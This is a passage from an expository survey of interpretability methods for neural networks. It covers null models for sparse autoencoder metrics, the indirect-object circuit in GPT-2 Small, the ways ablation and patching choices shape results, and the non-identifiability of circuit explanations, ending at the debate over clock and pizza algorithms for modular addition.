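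When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in language models, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. BatchTopK found a close match for 3 of the 3,200 features, although it still explained about 67% of the variance.

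An SAE can therefore reconstruct the data well while finding almost none of the true features. TopK's near-perfect result shows that the equal-frequency problem was solvable, so the other SAEs' failures can't be put down to the problem being too hard. The features in this data were independent, which is unrealistic, but TopK also did best on a separate benchmark with correlated features.

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues mainly used layer 12 of the language model Gemma 2 2B and gave each SAE 73,728 latents. They compared fully trained SAEs with three partly random kinds. In the first, the latents' directions were random and never changed. In the second, training could change each direction, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point had to stay at 0.8 or above. In the third, the encoder, the part of an SAE that determines which inputs activate each latent, was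 random and fixed.

They report that the partly random SAEs match the trained ones, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The interpretability score is the average accuracy of the latents' labels in detection scoring. The probing score is the accuracy of a probe that sees only one latent. In the editing test, the researcher changes latents to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, without altering its answer about which language people speak in Paris. The editing score is the average of success at changing the first fact and at preserving the second.

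The full results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents are more mixed:

| Kind of SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions nearly fixed | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single random version matches the trained SAE on every measure. The SAE with fixed directions scores 0.69 on probing but does badly on editing. The one with nearly fixed directions scores 0.73 on editing but does worse on probing.

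The editing result is weaker than it looks. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail completely at changing the country and succeed completely at preserving the language. Fixed directions score barely better, at 0.55. Nearly fixed directions do score well, but training can still change them substantially. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a latent restricted in this way has essentially no chance of aligning fully with a given feature. That is true if features lie in arbitrary directions, but a partial match may be enough for editing. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of about 0.3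 with such a feature, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

The probing result is stronger because it comes from directions that stayed fixed during training. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the size of the dictionary inflates the score. Among tens of thousands of latents, a few will track almost any concept by chance, much as a few of the salmon's voxels tracked the photographs. But this SAE had a trained encoder, so training could still shape what its latents responded to. With a random encoder, the score fell to 0.64, where guessing would give 0.5.

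The metrics can partly separate trained SAEs from random ones. Across two models and three layers, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, although some of those comparisons were against the weaker random versions. But the differences were often small, and someone who saw only a probing score of 0.69 could not tell whether the SAE's directions were learned or random.

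### How far the metrics are to blame

Korznikov and colleagues consider the defence that SAE latents may represent features in groups and so may not be meaningful individually. They answer that researchers label, steer and patch individual latents, so this defence would undermine the main uses of SAEs. They add that even when a probe could use five latents, the trained SAEs led the best random version by only 3% to 8%. However, in their results the lead was larger with five latents than with one in five of the six combinations of model, layer and SAE type, which gives the defence some support. They describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods and not a verdict on SAEs.

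In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) also finds fault with the metrics. Chanin took one SAE for the same layer of Gemma and repeated each test five times with different random seeds. On a common single-latent probing test, two single-run scores had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap of 0.03 between trained and partly random SAEs is smaller, although Korznikov and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging over three seeds. On the test of labels, the threshold was 0.016, so the 0.03 gap in interpretability may be real.

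Two other metrics did worse. Both measure whether removing the latents most associated with a concept affects that concept and leaves others alone. When Chanin removed 500 latents at a time, the scores fell as the SAE trained, so a barely trained SAE, which is a natural null model, scored higher than the finished one.

The most reliable metric in the audit was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Its threshold for a single latent was 0.004, about a ninth of the usual test's, but it still had trouble separating similar SAEs of the same type.

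A researcher who needs only the "France" latent can ignore most of these averages. They can train an SAE on a randomised copy of the model and find the latent that best fits the label. If Heap and colleagues' results are a guide, that latent will respond to the word "France" and little else. A latent that reflects something the model has learned should also be active on "the country whose capital is Paris".

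Interventions also need null models, because causal abstraction can yield perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) even on a language model with random weights. But a random network is not a useful null model for most interventions, because it produces no correct answer for a patch to change. For these, the comparison has to come from inside the trained network, for instance by making an equally large change to a randomly chosen latent.

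## Intervening on the network and reading the result

An intervention can show that a network depends on one of its parts, but researchers still have to interpret the result. Their debate about how to interpret such results has mostly focused on one circuit in GPT-2 Small, so that circuit is a good case to examine in detail.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tries to explain how the model finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple algorithm would find it by listing the names in the prompt, discarding any that occur twice, and giving the one that remains.

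The researchers built test sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the right name's score minus the wrong name's, here "Mary" minus "John". It averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of sentences, but this compares only the two names. The right name's average probability was 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy on the task at about 80%. The circuit therefore has to explain only the model's choice between the two names, which is less than its whole answer.

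### The heads and their proposed roles

Wang and colleagues searched GPT-2 Small backwards from the output using a method they call path patching. They took an attention head's activations from a sentence with three unrelated names and pasted them only into that head's direct connections to a chosen destination, while holding the other heads fixed. With the output as the destination, this showed which heads directly affect the answer. They then made those heads the destination and repeated the process towards the start of the model. The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups.

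| Group | Heads | Proposed role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Give a similar signal by attending from the second "John" to "went" |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Bring the signal to the last word and steer the name movers away from "John" |
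| Name movers | 3 | Attend from the last word to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over if the name movers stop working |

The evidence for these roles varies in strength. The name movers gave "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. To test whether these heads copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed names directly through each head's weights. The same name came out among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues mainly checked where the duplicate-token heads attend, and they say they omitted further checks for lack of time.

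### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues first tested faithfulness, which here means that the circuit's output matches the full model's. They ablated every head outside the circuit, and the logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's. They describe this as 87% of the model's performance.

But a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers, came within 0.1. Judged by faithfulness alone, it would be the better explanation, although it omits heads that the model can use for the task. The second test, completeness, is meant to catch such omissions. If *F* is the average logit difference, *C* the circuit, *M* the model and *K* any set of heads in the circuit, then

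|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

should be small. If *K* is the three name movers, the smaller circuit fails badly, because the full model still has its backups. The 26-head circuit did well when Wang and colleagues chose *K* at random or removed one group at a time. When they searched for the most damaging sets, however, they found a gap as large as 3.09, nearly the whole of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, so they gave little clue to what the circuit was missing.

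The third test, minimality, checks whether each head is needed. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal would reveal that head's contribution. With all four S-inhibition heads removed, for instance, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24, and restoring one raised it to 1.01. Every head passed, but a small effect was enough to pass. The weakest backup heads changed the logit difference by only 0.04, about 1% of its original value.

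All three tests kept the MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that alternate with the layers of attention heads. Removing every MLP layer except the first gave a logit difference of −1.1, meaning the model scored the wrong name higher than the right one. These layers evidently do something necessary that the circuit does not describe.

Wang and colleagues also predicted that, if the model works by detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" would make it choose the wrong name more often. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the share of wrong choices rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. This is good evidence that repetition matters, but it doesn't show which heads detect it.

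### How the score depends on the method

An ablation has to replace a head's output with something. Suppose a name mover's output contains both "a name comes next" and "the name is Mary". Zero ablation removes both, and may disturb later parts that rely on the head's usual output. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many sentences, which keeps "a name comes next" and removes "Mary". Resample ablation, a form of activation patching used to remove information, substitutes the head's output from one other sentence, so it may also supply a wrong name.

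In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same combination of methodological choices. They then rescored the indirect-object circuit in several ways. Wang and colleagues had described this circuit as a set of connections but tested it by mean-ablating whole heads. Ablating connections instead gave much higher scores. The test closest to the original claim, which ablated connections at specified words, gave a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.

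A circuit's score also depends on whether one averages the logit differences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, for an average of 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores. They also found that the circuit's score varied greatly from sentence to sentence, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have a good average score but match the full model poorly on many individual sentences.

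Miller and colleagues saw the effect of resampling most clearly in a circuit in the language model Pythia 2.8B for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced all the model's activations with averages, the model was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they resampled instead, using activations for an athlete in a different sport, the model was never right, because the new activations supplied the wrong sport. The circuit also scored 0% when tested with resampling.

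Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied how the choice of corrupted input affects the result. They ran the model on an altered sentence, restored one head's activations from the original, and looked for heads whose restoration changed how far the model recovered the right answer. When they altered the second "John", they found at most one of the three name movers. When they altered the first two names instead, nearly every version of the method found all three. Patching with the first alteration traces information about which name is repeated, while patching with the second traces the names themselves.

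The choice of metric also matters, because a probability can't fall below zero. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", the average probability of the original answer fell to 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. Their threshold for detecting a harmful head was a fall of 0.027. One of the two negative name movers lowered the probability by 0.022, so they missed that head when they used probability as the metric. Logits have no lower limit, and Zhang and Nanda found both heads using the logit difference.

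Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation is part of the definition of the task. A researcher should use zero ablation to explain why the model gives a name at all, and mean ablation to explain only which name it gives. A faithfulness score of 87% therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how they obtained it.

### When other parts compensate

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers by accident. They removed all three name movers, expecting the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had begun to do the same work. Someone looking only at the output would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. Path patching had avoided this problem because it holds the other heads fixed, so they cannot change in response.

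Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this. Hu and colleagues cite later work showing that the amount of compensation varies between inputs, so researchers cannot correct their measurements by a fixed amount.

A better solution is to intervene on the suspected backups as well. Hu and colleagues describe such an experiment on mice that had to remember which movement to make. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant brain area in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced it in both, activity did not recover before the movement was due. The comparison showed that each hemisphere could restore the other, which silencing only one would not have established.

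### States the network never reaches

An intervention can also exaggerate a part's importance. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, which stop singing normally when researchers suddenly silence one brain region, but recover their song when the damage to that region is permanent. The sudden silencing disrupts other regions that receive signals from it, so the immediate effect doesn't reliably show what the region itself does.

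In language models, random noise can cause similar disruption. Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding noise to a word's embedding, which gives the first layer an input unlike anything in training. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping the word for a similar one. On normal sentences, the name mover heads gave 58% of their attention to the right name. When noise was added to the second "John", they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. After a swap, they worked normally but attended to the other name.

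The choice between swaps and noise changed how important the S-inhibition heads seemed. After a swap, restoring these heads' output recovered the whole logit difference. After noise, it recovered only 49%, apparently because the noise had reached the name movers by other routes. Noise also made one early head look harmful, although other evidence suggests that the head helps. In a test of factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of some middle MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps.

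Zhang and Nanda call their evidence of unnatural states tentative, but still recommend swaps where possible. Even a swap carries some risk of creating such states, because the patched run combines activations from two different prompts.

### Switching on a dormant path

The most disputed problem arises when researchers patch one direction instead of a whole head or layer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can produce the predicted answer through a path the network does not normally use.

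Their smallest example is a network with an input *x*, three hidden units and an output *y*:

*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*)

*y* = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second unit could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero. Only the third unit carries the number from the input to the output.

Suppose a researcher patches from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1, along the direction *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2. This direction does not involve the third unit at all. The two runs have the values 5/√2 and 1/√2 along *v*, so the patched units are

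(1, 0, 1) + (5/√2 − 1/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1).

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if *v* had carried the number. The disconnected unit made the two runs differ along *v*, and patching in that difference switched on the dormant unit.

Something similar can happen in GPT-2 Small. Each of its MLP layers has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations cannot affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues ran a computer search for a direction that would make the model choose the wrong name when they patched in the value along it from a sentence with the first two names swapped. They searched in layer 8's MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found unimportant to the task, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every head and MLP layer adds its output.

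| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Model chose the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part the name movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

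After a reduction of 100%, the model scores the two names equally. Patching the direction in the residual stream works with or without its unread part, and patching the whole stream also works. The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction there, with an even stronger effect. The randomized MLP serves as a null model, so finding such a direction is little evidence of what the original MLP learned.

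Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because it would also reject the true direction in the small network, (0, 0, 1). The part of this direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that part alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8, so the true direction loses 80% of its effect. By the same calculation, the misleading direction loses only 60%.

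This calculation leaves the remaining part at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues note that the code Makelov and colleagues used rescales it to length 1, which they say makes the problem worse. But both directions then keep their full effect, because the small network has only one output, so the rescaled test rejects neither the true direction nor the misleading one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden units can swap the two directions' roles.

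Wu and colleagues also take the 4.2% score to mean that the search found nothing, because the same search has scored around 85% on other tasks. Makelov and colleagues argue that several parts of a circuit often share a signal, so reducing the logit difference by nearly half is a large effect for one part. More fundamentally, Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion", because activations normally vary in directions that don't affect later parts of the network. They see a patch that uses this variation as a discovery about the network's geometry.

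They may be right about the word, but the claim that layer 8's MLP normally supplies the name movers with the name to avoid still looks false. If it were true, patching the whole MLP should push the model towards the wrong name, and it does not. Comparing a single-direction patch with a patch of the whole component doesn't depend on the disputed way of splitting a direction into parts, so it is a sensible check on any single-direction patch.

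### What a part does

Even a sound intervention may show only that a part matters. Hu and colleagues distinguish this causal relevance from a part's causal role, meaning the operation it performs. To establish the role, researchers need an experiment where the proposed roles would produce different results.

The S-inhibition heads are a good example. Removing them ruins the circuit's performance, but they could be telling the name movers to avoid the name "John" or to avoid the place where "John" first appeared. Removing the heads would do the same damage in either case. Wang and colleagues therefore patched in the heads' output from sentences that changed the name, the position or both, and measured the logit difference:

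| Information about the name | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

If the heads carried only the name, the two columns would be the same. If they carried only the position, the rows would be the same. The results fit a sum of the two, approximately

logit difference = 2.31*p* + 0.99*t*,

where *p* is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and *t* is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, unrelated or reversed name. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name.

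This is much more informative than an ablation, though it does not show how the heads encode position. Wang and colleagues lengthened the start of the sentences without changing the distance between the two mentions of "John", and the logit difference stayed almost the same. The heads therefore probably use relative position.

### Testing six published circuits

A score such as 87% is also hard to judge without a comparison. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns three ideals for a circuit into statistical tests. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half the inputs. In the independence test, the performance of the model with the circuit removed should be unrelated to the full model's performance. In the minimality test, every connection in the circuit should matter more than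 most connections from random paths added to it.

They tested six circuits. Two were artificial, and their mechanisms were known because a program had been compiled into the network. Researchers had found the other four in trained networks. One of these four predicts a later year in phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19", and another completes variable names in the documentation of Python code.

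| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two artificial circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Disputed |

The last entry is disputed because the main text reports a pass, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's connections stood out from the random ones. The indirect-object circuit outperformed the full model on 24% of inputs, and the other three did on 3% to 10%. Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's connections, and half of the later-year circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

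The induction circuit passed the independence test, but this is weak evidence of independence. A circuit passes when researchers fail to detect a relationship, which can happen because they have too little data. Shi and colleagues used only 40 sequences for this circuit, and they acknowledge that they did not study how often the test misses a real relationship.

They also ran easier tests that compared the circuits with random ones. All four circuits from trained networks matched the model better than chance. Removing any of them also did more damage than removing a random selection of the same size from the rest of the model. But for the indirect-object and later-year circuits, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit alone. This did not happen with zero ablation, which is another reason not to judge a circuit by the damage from a single kind of removal.

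### Reading the outcome

These problems affect how to interpret the result of patching head A in the capital-city example. If the head carries the country, the patch should change "Paris" to "Rome". Each possible result supports a limited conclusion and leaves an auxiliary assumption to check.

| Result | What one may conclude | Assumption that could be wrong | Experiment to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
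| As predicted: the model answers "Rome" | Head A's output can determine which capital the model gives | Head A carries the country, and does not already carry the capital | Make the same patch in "the language of France is". If the head carries the country, the answer should be "Italian". |
| No effect: the model still answers "Paris" | Changing head A alone is not enough to change the answer | No other head carries a spare copy or compensates | Patch the suspected backups with and without head A. If only the joint patch gives "Rome", head A is involved. |
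| Wrong effect: the model answers "Madrid" or nonsense | The patch disturbs the computation, but not as the claim predicts | The patched state is normal for the network, and the words of the prompts line up | Patch from another prompt about France, which should leave "Paris" unchanged. If it does not, suspect the patch before the claim. |
| Partial effect: "Rome" becomes likelier, but "Paris" still wins | Head A may supply part of the signal | The effect is similar for every pair of countries | Score each pair separately. If the effect is consistently partial, add other heads until the answer changes. |

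## Looking for a rival explanation that fits as well

Suppose every experiment on head A goes as planned. Patching it turns "Paris" into "Rome", and the same patch makes the model complete "the language of France is" with "Italian". The explanation has passed its tests, but another that nobody has written down might pass them too. An explanation is identifiable if the chosen evidence and criteria single it out from its rivals. Statisticians treat identifiability as a precondition for reliable inference, because no amount of data can separate two hypotheses that predict the same data. Interpretability researchers have mostly taken it for granted. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, point to the habit of writing about "the circuit" for a task, as if there could be only one.

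### One small network, thousands of explanations

Méloux and colleagues used networks so small that a computer could check nearly every candidate explanation, to find out how many could pass the usual tests. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 ("A or B") and that the inputs are not both 1 ("not both"). An explanation has to name the steps the network takes and the neurons that carry them out.

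Researchers often find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues followed the same order. They ran every possible part of a network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, counting activations above a threshold as 1 and those below it as 0. They found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

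A second XOR network shows how one neuron can support several readings. One of its neurons is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are. The neuron computes "neither" if the cut is at 0.321 and "not both" if it is at −0.003. Another neuron in the same layer behaves the same way. XOR can use one gate of each kind, so the first neuron is "not both" and the second is "neither" in half of the circuit's 24 readings, and they are reversed in the other half. It might be better to describe each neuron as counting how many inputs are 1, but the search allowed only gates with two values.

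Other researchers start with an algorithm and search the network for neurons that hold its intermediate values. They score the match by interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of value swaps between inputs after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried this with just two XOR algorithms on the first network and found 159 mappings with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

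These totals overstate the disagreement. In the second network, the researchers found 12 perfect mappings, spread across four of the 56 formulas they tried. Two of those formulas, "'not both' and 'A or B'" and "not ('both' or 'neither')", use the same neurons and differ only in whether a high activation stands for a statement or its denial. The other two are related in the same way, so merging each pair leaves six mappings of two algorithms. Those six still conflict. Some place "A or B" in the first layer's first neuron and others in its third, and one of the algorithms works out XOR and then needlessly checks "A or B" again.

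### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many networks trained on various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for searches that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for searches that started with algorithms. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit with exactly one interpretation.

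When a network was trained on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no clear change. This is presumably because a network that computes more gates has fewer spare components. Adding noise to the training inputs nearly halved the number of perfect circuits but more than doubled the total number of readings.

A language model is much larger than these networks and performs many more tasks. The experiments suggest that these differences affect the counts in opposite ways, so nobody can extrapolate the counts to language models. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has far fewer chances to fail than it would on a task such as naming capitals.

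Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger, somewhat more realistic network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which have three neurons each before the output, contained 3,209 working circuits. Any of these can complete a working circuit in the earlier layers, so the whole network has either no perfect circuit or at least 3,209. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why. That seems fair, because language models also have redundant components, such as the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small.

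### A map that can match any algorithm

In the XOR search, each step of the algorithm had to correspond to particular neurons. Other alignment maps convert a layer's activations into a new set of variables, so that researchers can swap one variable and convert the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, then under mild assumptions a network that solves a task matches every algorithm that solves it, with perfect IIA.

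An invented example shows how this is possible. A network adds three numbers, and someone proposes an unusual algorithm to explain it. The algorithm notes whether the first number is odd, rounds that number down to an even one, adds all three, and adds 1 if the first number was odd. Suppose the base input is [4, 3, 5] and the source input is [7, 1, 2]. When "odd" from the source replaces "even" from the base, the algorithm gives 4 + 3 + 5 + 1 = 13. The following steps produce a map that makes the network agree, even if the network never checks whether a number is odd.

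1. Every input produces different activations, so the activations at any layer are enough to identify the input. The map can therefore contain a rule that recognises [4, 3, 5] and classes its first number as even.
2. The map puts "even" into one new variable and everything else about the input into the others.
3. The researcher replaces "even" with "odd". The new variables now describe [4, 3, 5] with an odd first number, which no real input could produce.
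4. Since no real input produces this combination, the map can translate it into any activations at all. It only has to use some that make the later layers output 13.

If the swap replaces "even" with "even", the map returns the original activations, and the output is right because the network solves the task, which is one of the theorem's five assumptions. The others are that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs always have different activations, that for any given output each layer has some activations that would produce it, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers with a neuron to spare in each. Sutter and colleagues admit that the assumption that every output can be produced from each layer can fail in theory, but they think it holds well enough in practice.

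The odd-number algorithm got its perfect score because the map contained the answers. The theorem shows only that such a map exists, and a researcher would still have to find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks to serve as maps. They tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names recur. Models of every size reached 100% IIA with random weights, even though such models cannot do the task. This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

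They also followed the largest of these models through training. It began to learn the task around step 3,000, but the most powerful map scored nearly 100% from the start. A map limited to rotations scored close to 100% only at the end, and its score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

Claims about location were equally fragile. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to detect whether the items in two pairs matched in both pairs or in neither. When the map was a rotation, the IIA of two algorithms dropped in the third layer, as if the intermediate results were no longer there. With a non-linear map, it was nearly perfect in all three layers. Another algorithm, which copies the first item, stayed near 50% with every map, apparently because the trained maps were not powerful enough to align it with the network.

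The flexible maps did fail one check. Their IIA was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, so the maps had evidently learned something specific to the training names.

### How far to restrict the map

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss anything the network stores in another form, but one who allows every map learns nothing from a high score. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a limit between these extremes, and they point out that an earlier debate about how powerful a probe should be was never resolved either. They recommend using linear maps when there is reason to think the features are linear, and deciding case by case otherwise. Either way, Lin and Liu would have researchers disclose the assumption that the match between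 network and algorithm still holds under intervention.

Some evidence supports using linear maps as a default. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, though there are clear examples in small recurrent networks. This evidence is weak because most searches have used linear methods.

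However, linear maps can match an algorithm the network does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a grammatical rule that no competent model of English should follow. Under this rule, a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine one takes a plural, so "the woman next to the counter" continues with "are". They trained a map that rotates the activations and then applies a linear transformation to two dimensions. Swapping one of the resulting variables made Pythia 1B favour the verbs the false rule predicts.

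The map had joined two unrelated directions, one that separates masculine from feminine subjects and one that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. It resembles the dormant path that Makelov and colleagues described, except that the model can normally use both directions for other purposes. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear map can join any two such directions if the inputs are far enough apart along one of them and close enough together within each class. They prove the same for rotations under stricter conditions, although rotations alone worked less well in the experiments.

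A parasite feature is more misleading when the proposed algorithm is plausible. To add 27 and 64, people carry a 1 from the units to the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B does this too, replacing its "carry" with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work had failed to find such a variable with rotations, but the more flexible map succeeded. Yet removing the two dimensions it used only lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions gave 99.12% ± 0.13 points. The model therefore seems to depend little on the supposed carry variable, although the drop is a little larger than chance would suggest and other parts of the model may have compensated.

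They also moved the activations to many points in the plane of those two dimensions and recorded how the answers changed. For a genuine feature, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region where the model produces plural verbs. For the parasite features, the sentences lay in a region where nothing changed, and they differed along a direction at right angles to the one that controlled the answer. This is a good check for any successful swap because it shows whether the model's own activations ever differ in the way the swap requires.

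Limiting the size of the map may also help. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network's representations using only linear maps that cannot enlarge the differences between activations. A similar limit might exclude some parasite features, since the proof for linear maps relies on stretching a small difference until it changes the output.

### The clock and the pizza

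Researchers have already had to choose between rival explanations of real networks. The best-known case concerns modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 = 2.

In both explanations, the network first places each number on a circle. In the clock algorithm, it then adds the two angles. One o'clock is at 30° and three o'clock is at 90°, which add up to 120°, or four o'clock. To add angles using coordinates, the network has to multiply the coordinates. In the pizza algorithm, it takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which requires only addition. The midpoint between one and three lies in the direction of two, and doubling that angle gives four. The pizza algorithm works badly for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre and hardly has a direction.

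The two algorithms therefore give different scores to a possible answer *c*:

clock: cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

Here *k* determines how quickly the numbers go round the circle. Both scores are highest at the right answer, but only the pizza score depends on the distance between *a* and *b*. The networks use several values of *k*, so two numbers opposite each other on one circle need not be opposite on another.

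In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues reported that small transformers with ordinary attention learned the clock algorithm, while those with constant attention learned the pizza algorithm. They argued that the pizza algorithm is easier for a network to implement because it requires an absolute value and no multiplication. The result seemed to show that similar networks can learn different algorithms for the same task. But *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues had checked the doubling step only by listing the neurons' outputs for every input, which shows that the neurons double the angle but not how they do it.

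Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. They grouped the neurons by the value of *k* and studied each group as a whole. In both the clock and pizza networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group, and the points filled a disc, whereas the clock algorithm would have put them on a circle. The neurons in both networks were also most active when *a* and *b* were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had considered distinctive of the pizza algorithm. The method could detect a difference, since a third kind of network, which receives the two numbers side by side, produced a four-dimensional doughnut shape.

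They also proved that the clock's circle cannot arise if each first-layer neuron just adds a wave that depends on *a* to a wave that depends on *b*, and the two waves meet certain symmetry conditions. Neurons in real networks nearly meet these conditions, but not exactly.

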